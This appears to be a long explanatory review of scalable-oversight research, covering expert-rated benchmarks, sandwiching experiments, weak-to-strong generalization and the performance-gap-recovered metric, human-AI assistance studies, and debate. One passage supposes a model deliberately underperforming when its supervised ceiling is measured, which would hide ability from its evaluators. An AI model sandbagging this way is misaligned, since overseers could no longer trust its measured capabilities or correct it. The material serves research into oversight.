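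One of the three remaining disagreements was about whether a person born without legs is as unfree as a person whose legs the government removed at birth. One rater scored the critique that used this example 0.35 overall, and the other three scored it between 0.70 and 0.78. The critique depends on an intuition, so rating it comes close to taking a side. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments reduces subjectivity substantially but does not eliminate it.

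The paper, whose text is dated September 2025, describes a version of the dataset with 951 critiques of 442 positions and 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presented a larger version in August 2026, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. In both versions, one person, Emery Cooper, rated about 99% of the critiques.

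A model's score on LMCA therefore depends heavily on how well it predicts Cooper's ratings. With a single rater, a lab can't distinguish individual error from shared error, and the rater's personal leanings affect the whole dataset as a shared error would. The other ratings provide some reassurance. On 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.139 on average, while those of GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, differed by 0.208. But the main raters created the dataset together and may have similar philosophical tastes. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

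The dataset also contains clues unrelated to the quality of an argument. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could score well partly by recognizing who wrote a critique. The raters could not see the source, but they could often guess it.

Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. From about 50 critiques with four to six raters each, the developers estimate that a model with ideal judgment would score around 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. This ceiling accounts for disagreement among the experts but not for mistakes they share, and a model that avoids a shared mistake will lose points.

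### Checking for contradictions

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA with two other tests. One of them, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), needs no answer key. It asks a model for several related probabilities or preferences and checks whether they contradict each other. For example, the probability that two claims are both true can't exceed the probability that the first is true, so the answers must satisfy

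P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose a model gives a 30% probability that a bridge can carry trucks, and another copy of the model, asked separately, gives a 40% probability that the bridge can carry trucks and will stay open all year. We can tell that at least one of these answers is wrong without reading the inspection report. Whatever the correct probabilities are, the two errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points.

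A consistent model can still be wrong. With answers of 90% and 80%, it would pass the test even if page 51 of the report bans trucks, and it would also pass by answering 50% to both questions. ACCoRD can therefore show that a model's reasoning is unreliable, but not that it is right. Its advantage is that it doesn't rely on experts' opinions about the answers, so their shared mistakes can't affect the score as they do in LMCA.

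Writing the tests still takes human judgment, because someone has to confirm that the rule applies to the questions. Models generated nearly 14,000 tests covering 18 kinds of constraint, but the index uses only the 567 that people checked and approved.

The index's other component is DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and the other two tests for 20% each. If a perfect model would score 85 on LMCA and 100 on the others, its index score would be

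0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score at 73.6. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate about a year later.

### Whether expert ratings predict results

The most direct way to check experts' judgment of research ideas is to carry the ideas out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, using ideas for language model research from an earlier study. In that study, experts preferred the ideas of an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to those of human researchers, without knowing who had written each one.

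For the new study, 43 researchers each received a random idea on a topic they had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The table shows the ideas' average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried them out.

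| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by one to two points on all four measures, significantly more than the human ideas' scores, and ended lower on each. But when each idea counts once, the final differences are not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the experts' initial preference for the AI ideas did not hold up, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

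This looks like a shared error that favored one group of ideas. Reviewers rated the AI ideas 1.17 points higher on effectiveness when judging the ideas alone, but 0.66 points lower when judging the finished projects. More reviewers at the start would have measured the initial lead more precisely, but would still have wrongly put the AI ideas ahead. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) repeats the original study's explanation that reviewers of a finished project always consider the experimental results, while reviewers of an idea often have to speculate.

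Poor execution is a less likely explanation, because reviewers gave the two groups almost the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality, although researchers spent an average of 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ones. The final scores are also expert opinions, and reviewers may share mistakes about finished papers, but by then they had experimental results to base their judgments on.

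Si and colleagues also found that an idea's initial score usually correlated only weakly with its final one. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. This matters for TASTE because a model wrote all of its proposals. If researchers overrated every AI proposal by the same amount, their comparisons between proposals would still be right. A weak correlation suggests that they may also have trouble telling which AI ideas are good. The study had only 24 AI ideas, from a different field and a much older model, so it is a reason to test TASTE's labels against results but not to dismiss them.

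### What a lab can do about it

When experts disagree because they want different things, the lab can ask a narrower question. It can tell the experts how much novelty should count, or ask only whether two people could finish the project in four months. But the narrower question may leave out what the lab cares about, because a project can be novel and feasible and still do nothing for safety. LMCA involves a similar compromise. Cooper and colleagues assume, but do not test, that good arguments lead people to the right conclusions, and a model that recognizes good arguments is useful to the extent that this is true.

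Baig and colleagues recommend matching experts to proposals by narrower specialty, since their researchers sometimes rated proposals outside their own areas. This should reduce misunderstandings and gaps in knowledge. But specialists in a small field have often read the same papers and may share its assumptions, so better matching could increase agreement without making the labels more accurate. For each group of items, a lab could add at least one expert who takes a competing approach to the same problem.

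Measuring outcomes is the best protection against errors that experts share, but it is expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, their 43 projects cost roughly $120,000 in fees and bonuses, excluding computing. A lab that can afford only a few projects should choose them at random from the whole range of expert scores. If it carries out only the ideas experts rated highest, it won't learn whether the rejected ones would have done better. Research finished after a model's training cutoff is a cheaper source of known results.

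Outcomes are much easier to obtain when a computer can run the experiments. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that implements AI-written ideas for training language models and measures whether they improve performance. Within ten rounds of search, it found methods that substantially outperformed standard ones. A lab could use a system like this to check its experts' predictions on questions with a measurable result. It would not help with the question that most concerns Bowkis and colleagues, which is how a powerful model will behave in situations too dangerous to test.

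If experts still disagree and no outcome is available, the lab can report the disagreement instead of choosing a single label. For example, if three of four researchers prefer one proposal, the lab can ask the model what share of researchers would prefer it and compare the answer with 75%. Four researchers give only a rough estimate of that share, so this comparison works better when averaged over many items. The lab can also report scores separately for agreed and disputed items. In TASTE, Fable 5 matched 64% of the gold labels when most outside ratings supported the label and 56% when most opposed it, but the second figure comes from only 16 pairs.

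## Checking that the model can exceed its labelers

A model that answers only 60% of the questions about inspection reports correctly may be incapable or misaligned, in Bowman and colleagues' terms, and better supervision would help only if it is misaligned. To find out which it is, a lab can train a copy of the model on gold labels and score the copy on fresh questions. If the copy gets 80% right, the model had most of the ability it needed, and training with the labelers failed to bring it out. If the copy stays near 60%, the model probably lacks the ability, although the new training may have failed too. The lab uses the copy only for measurement, keeps the questions it was trained on out of the test set, and does not use their gold labels in the technique being tested.

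The copy's score is the *supervised ceiling*. Fine-tuning a copy may take thousands of gold labels, but putting labeled examples in the prompt takes fewer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used as many examples as the model's context could hold, which was 160 for one dataset. If each label takes an expert half an hour, 160 labels take 80 hours.

### Four scores to collect first

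Before trying any technique, a lab should collect four scores on the same kind of test items:

- Labelers unaided: how often the labelers are right without the model's help.
- Baseline: how often the model is right after ordinary training or prompting with the labelers.
- Supervised ceiling: how often the copy trained on gold labels is right.
- Experts: how often a single expert, working alone, matches the gold labels.

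The table uses invented scores to show what a lab can learn from them.

| Labelers | Baseline | Ceiling | Experts | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64 | 80 | 90 | The task suits a sandwiching experiment |
| 60 | 61 | 62 | 90 | The model lacks the ability |
| 60 | 79 | 80 | 90 | Ordinary training already works |
| 82 | 70 | 80 | 90 | The model can't outperform these labelers |
| 60 | 64 | 80 | 70 | The experts may no longer be able to check the model |

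Wen, Ankner and colleagues collected most of these scores on a task where models easily outperform people. The task is to read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and say which one the man wrote. The gold labels come from the bloggers' own profiles, so no experts are needed. People were right on 60% of 100 test pairs. The model reached 80% with gold labels, but scored lower when the researchers prompted it with people's labels, which were only 53.8% accurate.

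The model also reached about 80% with a method that uses no outside labels. The method searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. Since nobody supplied any answers, the ability must already have been in the model.

The same method did no better than chance when the researchers decided to prefer any poem containing the word "sun". A language model can easily detect the word, but without gold labels it had no information about the researchers' preference. A supervised ceiling can therefore reflect information about what people want as well as the model's own ability, and a technique needs some way to get that information from the labelers.

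### Two forms of headroom

*Headroom* is the distance from the baseline to the supervised ceiling. Ziegler described a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a larger model scores better on the aligned metric, but a better training objective would bring a large gain at the same model size. In the strong form, larger models do no better, or level off far below what is possible. Ziegler accepted the weak form but preferred the strong one, because if scale doesn't help, the shortfall is probably a failure of alignment. He expected the same of future superhuman models.

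His example of the weak form was a project he had worked on at OpenAI, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They trained some to imitate the summaries that the posts' writers had added, and others with reinforcement learning based on labelers' comparisons of summaries.

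When a 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on comparisons, people preferred its summaries to the writers' own 61% of the time. For an imitation model ten times as large, the figure was only 43%, so training on comparisons helped more than a tenfold increase in size. Size also helped, since a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons did better still. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over an imitation model of the same size. With length held constant, people still preferred its summaries to the writers' about 65% of the time.

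The training objective may not explain all of the improvement over imitation. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, and the team could not afford to collect as many high-quality summaries for the imitation models. The labelers were also good judges of this task. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The project therefore found that a model can improve on imitation, but did not test whether it can improve beyond what its labelers can recognize.

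A lab can find out which form a task has by training models of several sizes with the baseline method and checking whether the larger ones score better on the aligned metric.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of a technique's success comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. *Performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

(technique − weak supervisor) / (supervised ceiling − weak supervisor)

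where each term is a score on the aligned metric, and the weak supervisor is whoever provides the labels, whether people or a smaller model. A technique that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

In the blog task, the labelers scored 60% and the ceiling was 80%. If a technique reached 72%, its PGR would be

(72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.60

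PGR is measured from the supervisor's score, whereas headroom is measured from the baseline. If ordinary training with the labelers already gives 68%, the baseline has a PGR of 0.40, and the technique has closed only 4 of the remaining 12 points. A lab should therefore report the baseline's PGR as well.

A mistake in the ceiling also changes the result. If the lab trains the copy too briefly and it reaches only 76%, the PGR becomes 12/16, or 0.75, and the technique looks better even though its own score hasn't changed.

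Sampling error has a larger effect when the gap is small. If the three scores have independent errors, each with standard error s, the standard error of PGR is approximately

(s / G) · √(1 + P² + (1 − P)²)

where G is the gap between supervisor and ceiling, and P is the PGR. With 1,000 test items, s is about 1.5 points. A PGR of 0.60 then has a 95% margin of about ±0.18 if the gap is 20 points, but about ±0.9 if the gap is 4 points. With the smaller gap, the lab can't distinguish a useless technique from a nearly perfect one. Scoring everything on the same items usually narrows the margin.

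Even with a wide gap, PGR is unreliable if one of the scores is imprecise. The labelers' 60% in the blog task comes from only 100 pairs, so their true accuracy could be between about 50% and 70%. Across that range, the PGR of a technique that scores 72% falls from 0.73 to 0.20.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced human labelers with small models. For most tasks, they fine-tuned a small model on the correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They used another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels, as the ceiling for the student's performance. All the models started as base models from the GPT-4 family, trained only to predict text. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

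The researchers tried this on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. The third was reward modeling for ChatGPT, where the model had to predict which of two replies people had preferred.

| Task family | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | PGR with an improved method |
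|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | About 0.25 with the smallest supervisor and largest student, often above 0.5 with larger supervisors | Nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when student and supervisor are close in size | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modeling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Higher by about 0.1 to 0.2 |

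Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, even though the training rewarded them for copying. But no single method worked on all three families.

For the language datasets, the improved method was a *confidence loss*, which trains the student to minimize

(1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own verdict)

where CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for disagreement. The weight α rises to 0.75 for the largest students, so a student that confidently rejects a label pays less for doing so. The method turns the student's probabilities into verdicts by counting half of each batch as "yes". This suits datasets that researchers have balanced in advance, but would need adjusting for others.

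For chess, the researchers used *bootstrapping*. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels puzzles for a still larger one, which labels puzzles for the final student. Bootstrapping gave only small gains on the language datasets and none on reward modeling.

Chess is also an example of strong headroom. With the smallest supervisors and ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy stayed roughly flat as student size increased, although the ceiling was much higher. On the language datasets, larger students recovered more of the gap, as in the weak form.

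The poor result on reward modeling is the most important for AI labs, because they use reward models to train their assistants. But the gold labels were the preferences of ChatGPT's own labelers, so even a PGR of 1 would mean only that the student had learned to predict their approval.

Burns and colleagues improved this result by first training the student on the text of the conversations without showing it which replies people preferred. This step also helped models trained on the correct labels, so the researchers measured the ceiling again with the step included. Using the old ceiling would have overstated the PGR. Suppose such a step raises a technique's accuracy from 72% to 75% and the ceiling from 80% to 84%. With a supervisor at 60%, the PGR is 0.75 against the old ceiling but 0.63 against the new one.

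They reached 0.3 to 0.4 by also stopping training when the score on correct labels peaked. But they described this as cheating, because someone with only weak labels wouldn't know when to stop.

Preference data remains difficult. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of at most 0.23, and that AI agents working on the same problem then raised it to 0.97.

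### Differences between small models and people

Burns and colleagues warned that their experiment differs from human supervision in two important ways. One is that a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably be good at predicting people's mistakes, and may learn to repeat them. The large models in the experiment had less opportunity to learn the mistakes of smaller ones, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

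To test what happens when copying is easy, the researchers included the supervisor's label in each question. Average PGR on the language datasets fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

They also created sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different mistakes. Students quickly learned to repeat mistakes that were all on the longest questions, but could largely ignore random ones. A lab that uses a small model in place of people therefore needs it to make similar mistakes to theirs, as well as match their accuracy.

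Later research supports this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more the mistakes of 12 pairs of supervisor and student models overlapped than their accuracies would produce by chance. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The researchers also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so using one strong model to supervise another may bring smaller gains.

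Theoretical work has started to explain which errors a student inherits. According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the harmful errors are those that the student's main internal features can express but the supervisor's can't. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the supervisor's accuracy limits the student, and that training too long on weak labels undoes the benefit. In mathematics, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a PGR of up to 1 on some models after improving both the labels and the choice of questions. None of these results shows how a student would respond to human mistakes. The blog task is a small test of this, and people's labels did not bring out the model's full ability on it.

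The other difference is that the students may have seen human answers to the test questions, or to similar ones, during pretraining, which could make their abilities artificially easy to bring out. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may be something no person has written down.

*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found signs that models had seen questions from HellaSwag, one of the 22 language datasets, though fewer than from the exam collection MMLU. Models were generally more likely to answer leaked questions correctly, but they still got some wrong.

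Burns and colleagues used image models to test whether students can improve without leaked answers. The students had learned from unlabeled images, and an older network, AlexNet, then labeled pictures for them.

| Student | Supervisor | Student trained on weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

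Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, so leaked answers can't be the whole explanation, at least for images. The table also shows why PGR is a poor way to compare different models. ViT-B/8 is 3.5 points more accurate than ResNet-50 after the same supervision, but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is so much higher.

Pretraining still matters even if the answers haven't leaked. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment with 471 snapshots of two language models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining. Models of about a billion parameters supplied the labels, judging how helpful and harmless replies were. The earliest snapshots didn't outperform these supervisors, but later ones did, with gains that eventually leveled off. Snapshots did better once a simple linear classifier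 could read the right answer from their internal activations. This suggests that weak labels mostly bring out what a model already learned in pretraining, but we can't tell from this experiment whether that was a general understanding of helpfulness or memories of similar judgments by people.

### When the ceiling is too low

The supervised ceiling is the best score a lab has obtained with gold labels, not a true upper limit, and it depends on the training method. On a subset of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues got an average of 82% by fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels, but 72% by training only a linear classifier on its final activations. If the supervisor scored 60%, a technique that scored 72% would have a PGR of 0.55 with the 82% ceiling and 1 with the 72% ceiling.

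Training too hard can also limit how good a model gets. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized a model heavily against an early reward model, its summaries eventually got worse, much as the answers did in Gao's experiment. A lab that trains its copy against a reward model should therefore check the copy's aligned score at several points during training.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) decided against using PGR in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* because some of their models exceeded the supposed ceiling. They trained models on competition mathematics, with human solutions and ratings for only the easiest three of five levels. A 7-billion-parameter model that used these ratings as a reward solved 34.0% of the test problems, more than models that had learned from solutions or final answers at all five levels. The method probably explains this, since ratings of individual steps contain more information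 than a final answer. Goel and colleagues point out that scores could also exceed the ceiling because the weak supervisor may know things that the student doesn't, and the usual ceiling leaves that knowledge out.

PGR can make a harmful technique look good when the ceiling is below the supervisor. Yao and colleagues proved that, in a simplified mathematical model, a student without pretraining stays below its supervisor even if it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 55% and the technique 57%, the formula gives −3/−5, or 0.60, even though the technique scores below the supervisor. PGR is meaningful only if the ceiling is clearly above the supervisor.

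A model could also hold back deliberately. Suppose it can score 80% but scores only 72% when the lab measures the ceiling. A technique that reaches 72% would then appear to have recovered all of the model's ability, with 8 points still hidden. If the model held back enough to score 62%, the lab might conclude that it lacked the ability and abandon the task. Training on gold labels discourages this because every deliberate mistake contradicts a label, but a short training run may not remove the behavior.

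Burns and colleagues assumed that base models have no long-term goals and don't deceive their trainers. Their experiments did not test this assumption, and it is less reassuring for a model that has already been trained as an assistant.

A lab can reduce these risks by trying several ways of measuring the ceiling, tuning each as carefully as the technique being tested, and keeping the highest score. If any technique exceeds the ceiling by more than sampling error, the ceiling was too low. The lab should also plot the copy's score against the number of gold labels. If the score rises quickly and then levels off, the labels have probably brought out an existing ability. If it keeps climbing, the copy may need more training, or it may be learning the task from scratch. If it is learning from scratch, the ceiling overstates what the model already knew, and a good technique will look worse than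 it is.

Poor elicitation can also make a technique fail. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score on chat preferences rose by only half a point, within the noise. The method relies on the strong model's own opinion of which reply in each pair is better, and the researchers had asked for that opinion as a single letter, A or B. The resulting preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect the model would judge better if it could reason before answering but have not tested this, so it is unclear whether the method itself fails at this scale.

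## Running the experiment and reading the result

Once a lab knows that its model can outperform the labelers, it can test whether the labelers are able to bring that ability out. Bowman and colleagues describe the experiment as a cycle:

1. The labelers apply the technique to the model, study the results and adjust what they are doing, without help from the experts.
2. They stop when they are confident that the model does the task well.
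3. Only then do the experts score the model. They compare it with a model that they have carefully supervised themselves.
4. The researchers revise the technique, and the labelers start again.

After several cycles, the researchers decide whether any version of the technique is good enough. If none is, they estimate how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

The experiment should test whether the labelers can tell when the model is good enough, because people who supervise a model that surpasses every expert will have to decide that for themselves. A lab that skips the second step and has the labelers stop after a fixed number of hours leaves this decision untested. One way to test it is to ask the labelers to predict the experts' score. If they predict 90% and the experts find 70%, the labelers would have released a bad model believing it was good, even if 70% is an improvement.

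Bowman and colleagues want techniques that let labelers succeed on the first attempt, before experts score any answers. Suppose the labelers in the bridge project write five prompts for the model, and experts would score the resulting answers at 58%, 62%, 66%, 70% and 81%. Labelers who see these scores will pick the last prompt. Without the scores, they might pick the third because its answers sound the most careful. The 81% measures what the model can do, but only the 66% measures how well these labelers can supervise it. If the model were more capable than the experts, nobody could supply the five scores.

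The researchers see the experts' scores between cycles, so a technique that works in its sixth version has had five rounds of expert feedback. It still has to work the first time on a new task with new labelers.

### People with a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues tested this design with one of the simplest possible techniques, letting labelers chat with the model. To make the experiment easier, they did not have the labelers train the model, and they used stored answers in place of experts.

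The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, and both tasks used questions with four answer options. The first task used MMLU exam questions, where the model had read far more than the labelers but reasoned poorly. The second used the QuALITY stories with their five-minute limit, where the model had the full text. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited five people for each task, and each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

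One person in the MMLU group scored 84% unaided, while the other four averaged 57%. The researchers excluded this person, as they had excluded a similar outlier on QuALITY. Including both outliers would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The exclusions are reasonable, but they make it harder to notice people whom the model doesn't help.

Participants saw the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This feedback would not be allowed in a strict sandwiching experiment, but it probably didn't inflate the scores much, because accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Any practice effect would also have favored the unaided round, which came second.

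| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY with five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model got its best result by writing 20 chains of reasoning per question and answering from the one that a preference model rated highest. On MMLU it also saw five solved examples. A person working with the model scores about 18 points higher on each task than the model answering directly, and about 10 points higher than the model's best result. The second comparison is fairer because a lab could get the rest of the 18 points through better prompting, without any people.

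The share of the distance from the best model to the experts that people closed is

(75.4 − 65.6) / (90 − 65.6) ≈ 0.40

on MMLU and 0.37 on QuALITY. (PGR would start from the unaided labelers and end at the model's supervised ceiling.) These shares are rough because Bowman and colleagues did not test any experts. The 90% is what MMLU's creators supposed a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% comes from an earlier study of people who answered without the time limit. If experts would really score 85% on MMLU, the share rises to 0.51, and if they would score 95%, it falls to 0.33. Both estimates are also for groups, so it may be fairer to compare them with the four-person votes, which closed 0.51 and 0.72 of the distance.

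Each score comes from four people answering the same 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of 4 to 8 points. The improvement over the best model is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The model also made people more confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, somewhat more than their accuracy did. With its four votes combined, the group was as certain as the scale allowed on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and wrong on about 16 of those. On QuALITY, it was equally certain on 89 questions and wrong on about 11 of those. Some of these errors came from people accepting plausible false claims that they knew too little to check.

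### What the people already knew

Bowman and colleagues' participants described asking the model for individual facts before asking for an answer, posing each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. If these methods caused the improvement, they might also help people supervise stronger models.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and the same pattern appeared in an unpublished repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered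 for themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. An unaided score of 57.2% then means that

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572

so k is about 0.43. If the person accepts the model's answer to everything else, and the model is right 57.2% of the time there too, the combined score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. People with the model actually scored 75.4%. In other words, they could have reached this score without ever catching the model in a mistake.

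The match doesn't prove that they did so. The model was probably less accurate on the questions people couldn't answer, in which case accepting its answers would have given a lower score. People also presumably talk longer about harder questions, so the transcripts can't show that talking made their answers worse. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy. That fits their explanation, since nobody knows the plot of an unfamiliar story, but people may also have checked the model's claims there. Several said they asked for quotations and looked them up.

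If the explanation is right, the improvement on MMLU will disappear as models get better. Suppose people are right about 95% of the answers they think they know. They become more accurate by overruling a model that is right 60% of the time, but less accurate by overruling one that is right 99% of the time.

### Two experiments with unfamiliar questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-option questions that few people could answer from their own knowledge, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. In both experiments, the model was right on three-quarters of the questions, so anyone who always accepted its answer could expect to score 75%.

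*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the paper, describes the smaller experiment in detail. In that experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. The instructions recommended the same ways of questioning the model that Bowman's participants had found useful. Half of the people also read two arguments by the model beforehand, one for each answer.

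People scored 55% alone, 69% with the model, and 73% with the model and both arguments. The model alone scored 75%, which is significantly better than 69% but not significantly different from 73%. Reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong and made them less inclined to follow it in general, but the overall difference between 69% and 73% was not significant.

In 72 conversations, people reached the correct answer even though the model had been wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 20 of these, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, combined information from its different replies, or did both. People can sometimes catch a model's errors by questioning it, but here they lost at least as much by rejecting correct answers.

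For the main experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. The participants stated how likely they thought each option was, read an answer by GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

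The group with the guidance scored 73% and the group without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Altogether, the participants spent around 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, research made them more confident in its answer. Many took finding no evidence against the answer as confirmation. One wrote that since nothing specifically disputed the AI's answer, the only possible conclusion was that it was correct.

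The guidance was also weak. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer. As Recchia and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment therefore provides little evidence about good guidance or about stronger techniques, such as a debate over several rounds. It does show that a technique can improve people's accuracy over their unaided score and still do no better than accepting the model's answers.

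### Debate when the judge lacks the text

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an answer the researchers assign. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it thinks is right, as an ordinary assistant would. A judge who always believes it is as accurate as the model, which makes open consultancy much harder to beat.

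Khan and colleagues used ordinary consultancy in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges could not read the story, but the models could quote from it, and a tool marked each quotation as genuine if it appeared in the text. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. After several weeks of practice rounds, 21 people each judged 47 new questions. The language-model scores come from a different mix of questions.

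| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the language-model judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. With a single consultant, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. Letting people ask the debaters questions made no difference. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

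The results are impressive, but the 88% does not show that the judges added anything to what the model knew. A language model that could read the whole story answered 92.5% of similar questions correctly. Someone who accepted its answer would probably have done at least as well as the people who read the debates.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions each and language models in every role. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three other models. When the judge could not see the text, debate again beat both consultancy and the judge answering alone, for all but the weakest judge. Judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over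 the judge answering alone. With debate, GPT-3.5 improved significantly, Gemini Pro 1.0 did not, and Gemini Pro 1.5 got worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

The results probably differ mainly because a debate can supply missing information more easily than missing ability. If a judge hasn't read the inspection report, one of the debaters has a strong incentive to quote the sentence from page 51, which is all the judge needs. But when a judge has the whole proof and can't follow it, the debaters can only add more steps to follow. The judges also differed. Khan's human judges had weeks of practice, while the language models had been trained mainly to answer questions directly, which the researchers suspect put debate at a disadvantage.

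In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One model solved a programming or logic puzzle, a second model (the critic) said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 points compared with having a single model defend its own answer. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of checking them. Later rounds of argument did not help.

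Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the stronger pairs were also the ones that benefited. But a lab can run the same check before it pays for a study with people, because labelers have little to gain from a critic that can't spot errors better than they can.

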